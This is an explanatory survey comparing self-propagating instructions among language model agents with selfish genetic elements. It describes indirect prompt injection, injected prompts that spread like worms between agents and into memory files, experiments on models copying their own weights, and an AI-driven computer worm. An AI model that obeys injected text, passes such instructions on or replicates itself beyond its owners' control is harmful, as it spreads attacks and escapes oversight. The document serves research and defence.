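# Self-propagating instructions in ecosystems of language model agents

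## Language model agents and instructions that copy themselves

A self-propagating instruction is text that leads an AI agent that reads it to pass a working copy to other agents or to its own later sessions. The text might be in an email, a project file or a chat message from another agent. Selfish genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of the rest of the genome, follow a similar pattern. Researchers were already describing self-propagating instructions in 2023. The subject has become more practical since then because people now run teams of agents that write to each other and keep notes, often with no person reading what they write.

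### Agents, their memory and their messages

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can do nothing else. A developer turns it into an agent by adding ordinary software that carries out some of what it writes. When the model's output contains a request to open a file, run a command or send an email, the software performs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. Programmers call these actions tools.

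At each step, the model can take into account only what is in its context, which is text of limited length. The context normally begins with the system prompt, in which the developer sets the agent's role and rules. The user's request, the agent's own earlier output and the results from its tools follow. When the session ends, the software deletes the context, and the model retains none of it. An agent that will need information later therefore has to write it to a persistent file, which survives between sessions. Some systems automatically load such files into the agent's governing instructions, so a sentence the agent wrote in one session can have the same authority as the developer's instructions in the next.

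These files can contain much of what people think of as "the agent". In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular early in 2026, the files that make one agent different from another total about 50 kilobytes, according to the essay *Personality self-replicators*. Anyone can download the rest of the framework, and it can use any of several models.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents worked as a team on a programming job split into a queue of subtasks. They shared one sealed-off computing environment, where they could read and write files, run commands, send each other private messages and keep notes in a memory file. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the software warned the agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one last turn to write to memory. A sentence could reach another agent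 through a message or a file, and could reach an agent's own next session through its notes. The paper also includes a simplified model of a much larger network, in which agents meet briefly, exchange messages and lose their context between sessions.

### One stream of text

A model receives its context as a single sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data, and the double bar means that the software joins p and d end to end. In the paper's example, an agent fixes software bugs. The developer supplies p, which asks the agent to read the bug report and repair the fault. The bug report is d, and a stranger may have written it. Joining the two does not prevent that stranger from putting their own requests in the report.

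Prompt injection occurs when an agent obeys text from an untrusted source as if its user or developer had written it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) calls an injection direct when the attacker types it into the system's input, and indirect when it is in a web page, document or database that the system processes later. Agents are mostly exposed to indirect injection because much of what they read comes from people their owners don't know.

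Earlier systems also mixed commands with data. Older telephone switches took their control commands over the same line that carried the voices, so a caller could operate them by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. In an SQL injection, an attacker fills in a form with text that the database runs as a command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is content.

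In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that the same fix can work for language models. A database engine processes commands and content differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning one that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its powers, and limiting what it can do.

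Developers label parts of the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to respect these labels, but the labels help less than one might expect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. Injected text occupied the same region of the model's representations as the trusted role it imitated, whatever its label. Even before the model produced any tokens, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. This gives some support to the view in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but not a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics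 that nobody can generally prove will work.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can prevent prompt injection perfectly if it represents instructions and data in one shared space and nothing in its architecture enforces a separation. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed, and developers can still put ordinary software around the model to control which actions an outsider's text can trigger. The success rate matters greatly for self-propagating instructions because they must succeed again with each new model that reads them. A defence that occasionally fails may therefore be enough to stop them from spreading, even if it offers little protection against a thief who needs to succeed only once.

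### Three requirements

Prompt injection accounts for an agent obeying a stranger. Spread takes more than that. A text is a self-propagating instruction when:

1. an agent that reads it acts on it;
2. as a result, a copy leaves that agent or outlasts the session;
3. the copy works again on whoever reads it next, whether another agent or the same one in a later session.

A host is an agent that holds a copy of the instructions. A carrier is the message, file, memory entry or tool in which the copy travels or is stored. A hop is one transmission from an infected agent to a new one. The payload is whatever the instructions make the host do besides copying them. It may be harmful, harmless or absent.

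The idea dates to at least February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues, described injected prompts that spread like worms, using a mock email assistant as an example. In March 2024, Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reported on Morris II, a demonstration worm that targeted AI email assistants. Its makers already distinguished replication, payload and propagation. According to McHugh and colleagues' summary, Lee and Tiwari studied "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions pass between agents in a single system.

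One run in *Mind Viruses* illustrates the requirements with a harmless payload. The experimenters gave one agent a system prompt to be devoted to whales and spread that devotion, with messaging as its only tool. The other agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, took up the theme and started a whale project. Agents that had begun the run without the payload messaged others about the project, and it ended up in their memory files.

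So hosts acted on the text, and copies both travelled and outlasted the session. It is harder to tell from this run whether the copies worked again, because the first agent could message everybody and could have converted the team of six by itself. The experimenters measured infection by having a judge model score how clearly an agent's final memory file advocates the idea, but that score doesn't show who converted the agent. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first agent reach only one other, so that the idea needed a second hop to spread further, adoption was low. The second agent did pass the idea on in some trials, so copies can work again, but this was clearly the hardest step.

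An injection that succeeds without copying itself is a borderline case. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's screening system to approve it. If the system complies, one undeserving candidate gets an interview, but the system outputs only a verdict and processes the next CV as usual. This is a one-off injection, because an applicant would have to plant another line to succeed again.

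An injection on a popular web page that a thousand agents read and obey may do far more damage than any self-propagating instruction has done. But it does not spread from one agent to another, so the number of victims depends on how many agents read the page, and removing the page ends the attack. If some agents save the text to their notes or paste it into other documents, removing the page is no longer enough, because live copies remain elsewhere.

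Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish between agents that a message has persuaded to spread an idea and systems whose shared memory stores incoming text word for word. The host writes the copy in the first case and the surrounding software does in the second. Both can meet the three requirements, provided the host's response to the text causes the copy to be sent on. A memory that stores every incoming document, however the agent responds to it, is closer to the well.

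A chain letter contains an instruction to copy it, but it doesn't qualify as a self-propagating instruction among agents when people do the copying. It does qualify if an agent forwards it because of that instruction and the agents that receive it do the same. It doesn't qualify if the agent's owner said "send this to my friends", because the agent is then forwarding it on the owner's order. Whether anyone believes the letter doesn't matter. *Personality self-replicators* likewise says that whether an agent's invented personality is "fake" is as irrelevant to its spread as the truth of a chain letter's contents.

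A team convention can be a useful self-propagating instruction. In a software project, for example, a rule might require every handover note to end with a list of open questions. If a developer typed that rule into a file that all the agents load, the agents follow it without copying it, and it lasts because the file stays in place. If instead each agent finds the rule in the previous note, follows it, and writes it into the next one, the rule meets all three requirements. The definition does not require harm, and a defence that blocked everything agents pass on to one another would also block a normal way of handing over work.

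### Copied weights and computer worms

Press reports about "self-replicating AI" are usually about a model that copies its own weights, rather than instructions that copy themselves. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what a model writes. To replicate in this sense, a model has to obtain money or computing resources, copy its weights off the machine that holds them, start them up on new hardware and stay running there. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used RepliBench to test five leading models on these four abilities. They found that the models could manage many of the components of replication but did not yet pose a credible threat.

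By May 2026 the safety group Palisade had models copying themselves to other computers in a test, though Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* cites a security specialist, Jamieson O'Reilly, who likened many such test environments to "soft jelly". Models are also large, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. By contrast, a self-propagating instruction can be a few sentences long, and it spreads between agents without moving any weights because it runs on whatever model each agent already uses.

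*Personality self-replicators* describes an intermediate case, in which an agent uploads its 50 kilobytes of files to a rented server and starts a second instance of itself. In the essay's example, the owner asks for the copy, so the files are not a self-propagating instruction. They would be if they led every new instance to copy itself in turn, but they would spread by creating new agents instead of converting existing ones.

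Computer worms that use a model to plan their attacks are easily confused with self-propagating instructions, because both are called "AI worms". Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes a worm as malware that spreads between devices autonomously. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, and patching the flaws they rely on stops them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that works out an attack for each machine it encounters, using a freely downloadable model that runs on a single graphics processor. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated test network of 33 machines. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 per run, and its longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It also used published advisories to exploit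 three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

That worm runs on a language model, but it spreads by copying a program to new machines, along with the model itself when a machine has a suitable processor. It gets in through a software flaw or a bad configuration, so the target doesn't need to run an agent, and nothing on it has to read a message and be deceived. Patches and stricter login rules block the worm's entry, but they do little against a malicious instruction in an email that an agent is allowed to open. Guan and colleagues list self-replicating prompts against email assistants as separate, earlier work.

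In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which warns that small models may be months away from spreading like computer worms across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. The model's weights would be part of the malware. Zhou and Freeman expect the spread to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because there is no central point to switch off.

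*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers got a 26-billion-parameter model to run, slowly, across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. In a separate simulated network of eight machines, a worm running on GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to the claim that such a worm is nearly here, but they do not disprove the skills the researchers measured.

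One result from the Anthropic tests comes close to self-propagating text. According to Nolan, the first generation of small models completed the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations, which could read notes written by earlier copies, managed it up to 84% of the time. The notes remained after the models that wrote them were gone, and they changed what later copies did. But the order to spread came from the experimenters, not from the notes.

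## Selfish genetic elements and the condition for their spread

Most genes become common because organisms that have them leave more offspring than organisms that don't. A selfish genetic element instead becomes common by reaching more than its fair share of a host's offspring. It can keep spreading even when every host would do better without it.

Most animals and plants have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm (a gamete) receives one chromosome from every pair. A gene on only one chromosome of a pair therefore reaches half the gametes, which is its fair share. An organism with one copy of the gene is heterozygous for it, and an organism with a copy on both chromosomes is homozygous.

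### Parasitic chromosomes and selfish DNA

According to *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018), Sergey Gershenson reported one of the early exceptions in 1928, a fruit fly X chromosome that was reaching too many of the offspring. He noted that the resulting surplus of daughters might drive a population extinct.

The first clear statement of the general idea concerned B chromosomes, which are extra chromosomes that a plant or animal can live without. Östergren (1945), in *Parasitic nature of extra fragment chromosomes*, thought that many of them had no useful function for the plant and led an "exclusively parasitic existence". Some botanists had reasoned that B chromosomes must be useful because they persisted, but he wrote, in a line that Ågren and Clark quote, that they "need only be useful to themselves".

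*The Role of Selfish Genetic Elements in Eukaryotic Evolution* (Hurst and Werren, 2001) describes an extreme case, a B chromosome called psr in the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. The wasp's fertilised eggs normally become females, with two sets of chromosomes, and its unfertilised eggs become males, with one. When a sperm carrying psr fertilises an egg, the father's other chromosomes fail to condense properly and disappear at the first cell division. In every generation, psr therefore destroys the rest of the genome it arrived with, and an egg that would have become a daughter becomes a son with psr and his mother's genes. Psr gains by being in a male because males pass it to nearly all their sperm, whereas females pass on an unpaired chromosome of this kind only about 10% of the time.

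The idea reached a wide audience in April 1980, when *Nature* printed two papers on it back to back. Both started from a puzzle about genome size. Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, pointed out that some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, and found it implausible that a salamander needed 20 times as many different genes. Doolittle and Sapienza (1980), in *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution*, objected to the habit of explaining every stretch of DNA by its contribution to the organism's phenotype, or observable traits. In a passage that White (2012) reprints in *Quote of the day*, they describe cells as environments in which DNA sequences replicate, mutate and evolve. A mutation that helps a sequence persist inside cells will become more common whether or not the organism benefits, which they called "non-phenotypic selection". They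 argued that once biologists have shown that a sequence has such an advantage, its existence needs no other explanation.

Orgel and Crick compared the spread of selfish DNA to that of a "not-too-harmful parasite" and estimated how slowly hosts would lose it. If the burden on the host is proportional to the length of the DNA, then 1,000 surplus base pairs (the letters of DNA) in a genome of a billion put the host at a disadvantage of one part in a million. Competition between organisms would take several million generations to remove them. The burden becomes serious only when selfish DNA makes up a large part of the genome.

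Their definition was narrower than the one biologists use now. They wrote that selfish DNA spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the phenotype. That December, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza clarified that they meant the organism's phenotype, since the parasitic DNA could also be said to have one. The definition left out elements that stay in one place on a chromosome and are passed to extra offspring by other means.

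Werren, Nur and Wu coined the term "selfish genetic element" in 1988, defined it formally and reviewed all the kinds then known, according to Ågren and Clark. Under Hurst and Werren's later version of the definition, a selfish genetic element has a transmission advantage over the rest of the genome and a neutral or harmful effect on the organism's fitness, its capacity to survive and reproduce. A gene that spreads because it helps its host doesn't qualify. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe selfish elements as widespread across the tree of life, though biologists once considered them oddities.

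### Distorters, transposable elements and plasmids

A segregation distorter is a gene, or a block of neighbouring genes, that ends up in more than half of a heterozygous parent's working gametes. Some distorters act in females, where meiosis (the cell division that makes gametes) yields one egg and some small cells that produce no offspring. These distorters tend to end up in the egg. Others act in males by disabling the sperm that lack them.

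The best-studied distorter is Segregation Distorter, or Sd, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It produces a shortened version of a protein that helps move material into and out of the cell nucleus. Sperm with a sensitive version of another stretch of DNA, called Responder, then fail to mature. Sd usually sits near an insensitive Responder, so its own sperm survive, and up to 99% of the offspring inherit it. If the two were separated, Sd could end up beside a sensitive Responder and destroy the sperm carrying it. Hurst and Werren explain that distorters are often found inside inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have flipped round. An inversion rarely exchanges pieces with its partner chromosome, so the distorter and the insensitive Responder stay together.

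Transposable elements gain their advantage by moving. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. One class makes an RNA copy of itself, which the cell turns back into DNA and inserts somewhere else. Another class cuts itself out and reinserts itself elsewhere. This can also increase the number of copies, because the cell often repairs the gap by using the matching chromosome as a template, which puts the element back where it was.

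A parent with one copy of a transposable element passes it to half its gametes. If the element also inserts a copy into an unrelated chromosome, three quarters of the gametes will have at least one. Over many generations, this copying can fill much of a genome. According to Hurst and Werren, transposable elements make up over 50% of the maize genome and 45% of the human genome. Norway spruce has about as many genes as the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*, around 30,000, but Ågren and Clark report that accumulated transposable elements have made its genome some 100 times larger. Most insertions do little damage, but some break a working gene, and researchers have linked insertions to haemophilia and cancer in humans. Hosts silence many of these elements with small RNA molecules.

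Plasmids work differently because bacteria don't make eggs and sperm. A plasmid is a small piece of DNA, usually a loop, that is separate from a bacterium's chromosome. When the cell divides, both daughter cells normally inherit the plasmid. Some plasmids also have genes for conjugation, in which the cell passes a copy of the plasmid to a neighbour through direct contact and keeps its own. Such a plasmid can slow its host's growth and still become common if it spreads to new cells fast enough to make up for the slower growth. *The new biology* (2007) cites experiments in which harmful conjugative elements spread through bacteria. Many plasmids help their hosts, for example by making them resistant to an antibiotic, and those are not selfish under the definition above.

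A plasmid can also increase its share of a population without moving between cells. In a toxin-antidote system, the element makes both a toxin and an antidote. The toxin reaches all the daughter cells, but only those that inherit the element can keep making the antidote. The others die or grow poorly. Researchers first found such systems in bacteria about four decades ago and later in fungi, plants and invertebrates. In 2026 *A Vertebrate Toxin-Antidote System That Sabotages Mouse Embryogenesis* reported a selfish element on mouse chromosome 1 that spreads through mothers.

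### When a rare element spreads

Whether a selfish genetic element spreads depends on the size of its transmission advantage relative to the harm it does to its host. Scott and West (2019) derive the condition for spread in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, assuming a large, randomly mating population of organisms with two sets of chromosomes.

The transmission bias, t, ranges from 0 to 1. A heterozygous parent passes the element to (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, which is half of them when t = 0 and all of them when t = 1. A host with the element loses a fraction c of its offspring, and the model assumes that a single copy causes the full loss.

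While the element is rare, two hosts hardly ever mate, and nearly every host is heterozygous. Suppose the population is steady in size, so that an organism without the element has two offspring on average. A host then has 2(1 − c) offspring and passes the element to (1 + t)/2 of them. The number of copies that each copy leaves in the next generation is therefore:

2(1 − c) × (1 + t)/2 = (1 − c)(1 + t)

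The element spreads if this factor is greater than 1. Multiplying out gives 1 + t − c − ct > 1, which is the same as c < t(1 − c). The right-hand side is what the element gains through its bias among the offspring that remain, and the left-hand side is what it loses because its host has fewer of them. Rearranged, the condition is:

c < t/(1 + t)

An element with t = 0.9 reaches 95% of a heterozygous host's offspring. If it also reduces the number of those offspring by a fifth (c = 0.2), its number of copies grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 each generation. At that rate, it goes from one chromosome in ten thousand to one in a hundred in 11 generations. A beneficial gene would have to increase its hosts' number of offspring by 52% to spread as fast.

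| Transmission bias t | Share of a heterozygous host's offspring that inherit the element | The element spreads if its cost is below | Factor per generation when c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 9% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 47% | 1.52 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1.60 |

With t = 1 the factor is 2(1 − c), so an element can spread if it reduces its host's offspring by less than half (c < 1/2). For example, a distorter may kill the half of the sperm that lack it. If every dead sperm meant one fewer offspring, the host would have half as many offspring and all of them would inherit the distorter, which is the same number that would inherit an ordinary gene. The distorter gains only because males make far more sperm than they need, so the surviving half can father nearly as many young.

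The factor of 1.52 applies only while the element is rare. As it becomes common, more of its copies are in homozygous hosts, where there is no rival chromosome to displace, so it spreads more slowly. If half of all chromosomes have the element in the example, the model puts the next generation at 68%. When nearly every organism has the element, the few remaining ordinary chromosomes are mostly in heterozygotes, which have the same reduced fitness as the homozygotes around them but pass on the ordinary version less often. The frequency of the ordinary version is then multiplied by 1 − t each generation. In this model, an element that can invade always goes to fixation, meaning that every chromosome of that type ends up with it, and every organism's fitness is then reduced by c.

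This result depends heavily on two assumptions. Scott and West hold t and c constant as the element spreads, and they leave out suppressors, which in their model can spread when they harm the host less than the element does. They chose to model a biased meiosis mainly for simplicity. They are interested in elements that gain by changing a trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, and they modelled three such cases separately.

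### Outcrossing and confinement to one lineage

That calculation depends on the element getting into offspring that would otherwise not have had it. This can't happen in a species that reproduces by cloning, because all of a host's offspring already have the element and no mate brings in a chromosome without it. The gain from t disappears and only the fitness loss c remains, so the element's share is multiplied by 1 − c each generation, relative to lineages without it. With c = 0.2, its share falls to about a tenth of its starting value in ten generations. In an outcrossing species (one whose members mate with unrelated partners), with the same c and t = 0.9, its share would grow more than sixtyfold in that time.

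Hickey's 1982 model showed that transposable elements can spread through an outbred population even when their cutting and inserting causes harmful mutations. Inbreeding hinders selfish elements as cloning does, though less completely. In a line of self-fertilising plants, the share of heterozygous plants halves each generation, so soon nearly every plant has two copies of an element or none. A distorter has no rival to compete with in a plant that has two copies, and it is absent from the rest. Its harm also stays in the family that has it. Hurst and Werren's first "rule" of selfish genetic elements is that a species that outbreeds more should have a greater diversity of them.

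*Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations* describes a direct test using VDE, a gene for an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has VDE, so both chromosomes end up with it. VDE's frequency rose from 0.21 to 0.55 over four generations in six outcrossed yeast populations, but didn't change in the inbred populations. The data fitted a model in which 74% of a heterozygote's gametes inherited the gene (t = 0.48).

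This is good evidence that mating between lineages controls the spread. It is weaker evidence about harm, because VDE changed the yeast's ordinary growth by less than 1%. B chromosomes are a better test of that, since most of the well-studied ones lower their hosts' fitness. Hurst and Werren report that they are more common in outbreeding plants than in inbreeding ones. *Selfish DNA and breeding system in flowering plants* (1998) explains that outcrossing keeps reinfecting lines of descent that had been free of them. In an inbred or asexual species, selection acts only between lines, so a parasitic chromosome either disappears or becomes harmless or useful. In the same paper's model, outcrossing inhibits the spread of B chromosomes that help their hosts.

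Selfish genetic elements can enter new lineages by routes other than sex. Plasmids do so by conjugation, and Orgel and Crick expected selfish DNA to spread even faster if viruses moved it between individuals, as long as it reached the cells that make eggs and sperm. Sex can also hinder the elements. Bast, Jaron and colleagues, who compared yeast grown with and without mating, point out that sexual reproduction also brings mechanisms that keep transposable elements in check.

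Population size is a more serious complication. When a species begins to self-fertilise, its effective population usually shrinks, meaning that fewer individuals contribute to later generations. Chance then has more influence on which lineages survive and small differences in fitness have less, so a lineage with a mildly harmful element can replace one without it. Ågren and Clark note that this leads to the opposite prediction, that self-fertilising species will have more selfish elements. Hurst and Werren mention laboratory cases in which inbreeding was associated with more transposition, and suggest that a population founded by a few individuals might sometimes accumulate elements faster. The rule should therefore be most reliable for large populations and strongly harmful elements.

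### Elements that stop short and populations that die out

The t-haplotype, a distorter in mice, has a strong advantage but never takes over. Ågren and Clark report that more than 90% of the gametes heterozygous mice produce carry the t-haplotype, which corresponds to a t above 0.8. But embryos with two copies die. The haplotype lies in an inverted region that also contains damaging mutations, which do little harm when the mouse also has a normal copy of the chromosome.

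While the element is rare, it gains because nearly all its copies are in heterozygotes. As it spreads, two copies more often end up in the same embryo, and both are lost when the embryo dies. Suppose, for simplicity, that every homozygote dies, heterozygotes suffer no harm, and the bias works in both sexes. If a fraction p of chromosomes have the element in one generation, the fraction in the next is p(1 + t)/(1 + p). The element therefore becomes more common when p is below t and less common when p is above it, until it settles at p = t. With a bias of 0.8, it would settle at 80% of chromosomes. In real mice the balance is lower, because the bias works only in males. Other variants of the t-haplotype leave homozygotes alive but sterile, which also prevents their copies from being passed on.

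Biologists understand some other cases less well. The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has an X chromosome called SR that kills all sperm with a Y chromosome, so SR males father only daughters. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) write in *Ancient gene drives* that one would expect such a chromosome either to reach fixation or to lose its advantage to suppressors. SR has done neither, though it is more than a million years old. It reaches a frequency of at most about 30% near the US-Mexico border and is absent in Canada, a pattern that has hardly changed since the 1930s. In the laboratory, however, SR can spread through populations and cause their extinction.

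Something in the wild must hold SR back. Price and colleagues consider several possibilities, including that SR harms females that carry it, and that SR males, which make fewer sperm, do worse when their sperm compete with those of other males. They regard it as unsolved why SR is stable and why decades of searching have found no suppressor. The case suggests that neither t alone nor a cage experiment is enough to predict what will happen to an element in the wild.

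Known distorters may also be a misleading sample. Once a distorter reaches fixation, no heterozygotes remain in which biologists could see it outcompete a rival. They may discover it only by crossing the population with one that lacks it. Ågren and Clark observe that virtually every known distorter has some opposing force acting on it. We would expect this even if many others had met no opposition and reached fixation unnoticed.

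The condition for spread compares only hosts with non-hosts, so an element can keep increasing its share while the total number of organisms falls. A species that produces a large surplus of young may survive losing a fifth of them, but one that barely replaces itself will not. Orgel and Crick likened unlimited copying to a "cancer" of the genome that would end in the extinction of the genotype that allowed it.

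Distorters on the sex chromosomes, which Hamilton modelled formally in 1967, are the most dangerous. A male with a driving Y chromosome fathers mostly sons, who do the same. Females become scarcer in each generation, and if the chromosome reaches fixation there may be none left. A driving X is somewhat safer, because one male can fertilise several females.

Lyttle tested the idea by attaching Sd to the Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* and releasing the flies into population cages. In some cages the new Y went to fixation and the population died out for lack of females. In some wild populations of two *Acraea* butterfly species, a bacterium that kills male embryos has become so common that many females go unmated. Hurst and Werren found no confirmed case of a sex-ratio distorter causing an extinction in nature, but they point out that a population lost this way could no longer be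 studied.

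## How far the genetic comparison holds for text

The condition c < t/(1 + t) assumes a fair share of one half, a rival version on the partner chromosome, and copies that travel through the host's offspring. Text that passes between agents has none of these features. The comparison with genetics can still help, but only with predictions that don't depend on them.

| In genetics | Among agents | What matches | What fails |
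|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish genetic element | Self-propagating instruction | Both gain copies through what their hosts do, and neither has to help the host. | A gene has a fixed place and a rival for it. An instruction has neither, and agents can reword it. |
| Organism | Agent | Both carry copies and can suffer from them. | An organism reproduces. An agent's owner decides whether to run it, duplicate it or delete it. |
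| Inheritance | Persistent files | Both take a copy into the next generation or session. | An agent can pick up a copy at any time, and anyone with access can edit the file. |
| Outcrossing | Contact between agents | Both bring copies into lineages that had none. | Mating combines two genomes in an offspring. A message moves one text, and can reach many agents at once. |
| Suppressor | Defence | Both reduce the transmission advantage, and both may cost the host something. | A suppressor arises by mutation and takes generations to spread. A developer can write a defence and install it everywhere in one update. |

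The conjugative plasmid is a closer counterpart than the segregation distorter, because an agent that forwards an instruction keeps its own copy, as a bacterium does in conjugation. An agent forwards most of its email to nobody, but a self-propagating instruction in the same inbox might reach a hundred agents. Text therefore has no counterpart to the rule that a distorter must reduce its host's offspring by less than half to spread.

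A stored copy of the instructions is also less reliably passed on than an inherited gene. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with a copy in the file that the software loads into their system prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents with the copy in some other file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Defences can also get an existing copy removed, which suppressor genes can't do. Agents that had a warning about self-spreading ideas in their system prompt sometimes persuaded an infected agent to remove its copy.

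Even the choice of organism is open to dispute. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole trained model as the organism, and fine-tuning, distillation and training successors as its reproduction. An instruction in an agent's notes is then a trait acquired during life, which descendants inherit only if it gets into training data. This mapping suits questions about how models change over years, but treating the agent as the organism is more useful for studying texts that spread within days between agents running the same model.

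### The argument in four premises

In 1970 Richard Lewontin set out minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit the differences. As Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out, the conditions do not require DNA. Applied to instructions, the argument is:

1. Agents copy instructions that they read.
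2. The copies vary, and later copies keep the differences.
3. Some variants spread better than others.
4. Variants that spread better therefore become more common, whatever they do to the host.

The experiments with several hops showed that agents copy instructions themselves. This matters because prompts can also evolve when something else copies them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of 20 agents that differed only in their system prompts. Every agent answered one arithmetic problem per round. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rule or their results.

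In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token of output, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell even though that market didn't reward wrong answers, because it favoured prompts that made the model write less, and a model makes more mistakes when it writes out fewer steps. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the surviving prompts descended from a single founder.

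This is good evidence that blind selection can change prompts quickly and cause damage that nobody selected for. But the prompts didn't copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, illustrates this distinction with bus timetables, which engineers improve with evolutionary algorithms even though timetables cannot copy themselves.

The genetic comparison assumes that copies vary, which is less certain than it looks. A perfect copier can't evolve, and Hintze notes that selection generally pushes mutation rates down, because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. Software can reduce the rate to zero, which organisms can't do. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, gives computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because, although the most infectious survive, they often don't mutate.

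Hintze's own replicators were small models that output the program used to train them. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every change in the others was fatal, since almost any error breaks a program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless change appeared in one comment, and all 20 offspring of that program inherited it. Ordinary language tolerates more change than code, since an agent can reword a request and the next reader may still act on it.

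People introduced the same kind of variation before agents existed. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) followed texts that Facebook users posted as status updates between 2009 and 2011. Those that spread widely typically included instructions to copy them, because the site had no "share" button yet, and users changed the wording as they copied. A button that reproduces a post exactly removes this variation, as do agents that forward a file unchanged. Agents that paraphrase may lose the message altogether, as happened to several ideologies in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

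The same team tested whether variants differ in how well they spread. They ran four instructions, each telling agents to carry out a particular action, through chains of 20 hops. To make changes easy to trace, they erased everything between hops except the file that becomes part of the system prompt. All four instructions reached the last hop. Two accumulated changes. In the other two, changes appeared but soon disappeared, and most of the final copies matched the original. The researchers then tried each surviving version on 50 fresh agents, and some versions infected more agents than the original had.

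That is the most direct support for the argument so far, but it comes from a very artificial setting. With 50 trials, an infection rate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modestly higher rate could be due to chance. Even if a late version is better, that doesn't prove selection improved it, because the model that rewords the text has its own tendencies, which may change every copy in the same direction.

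Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with this by running a third population in which the software removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs the rise wasn't statistically significant, but it was large enough that they couldn't rule out a bias in the rewording. Papadopoulos and colleagues found something similar in their texts. The successful ones shared a peculiar style, but it was about as common in new texts that the same model wrote without any selection. The style may help texts spread somewhat, but the model's habits explain most of its presence.

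A text's effect on its host does matter to selection, but only when it changes how many further copies the host makes. For example, a text spreads less if its payload stops an agent from sending messages or leads the next agent to refuse.

### Foresight and domestication

Attackers and models write with foresight, so a new version can outperform the last without any selection among copies. Boudry and Friederich developed this objection in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between companies would expose AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish and hungry for power. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have mostly produced friendly, obedient animals, because they kill aggressive dogs or don't let them breed. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the outcome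 depends heavily on that.

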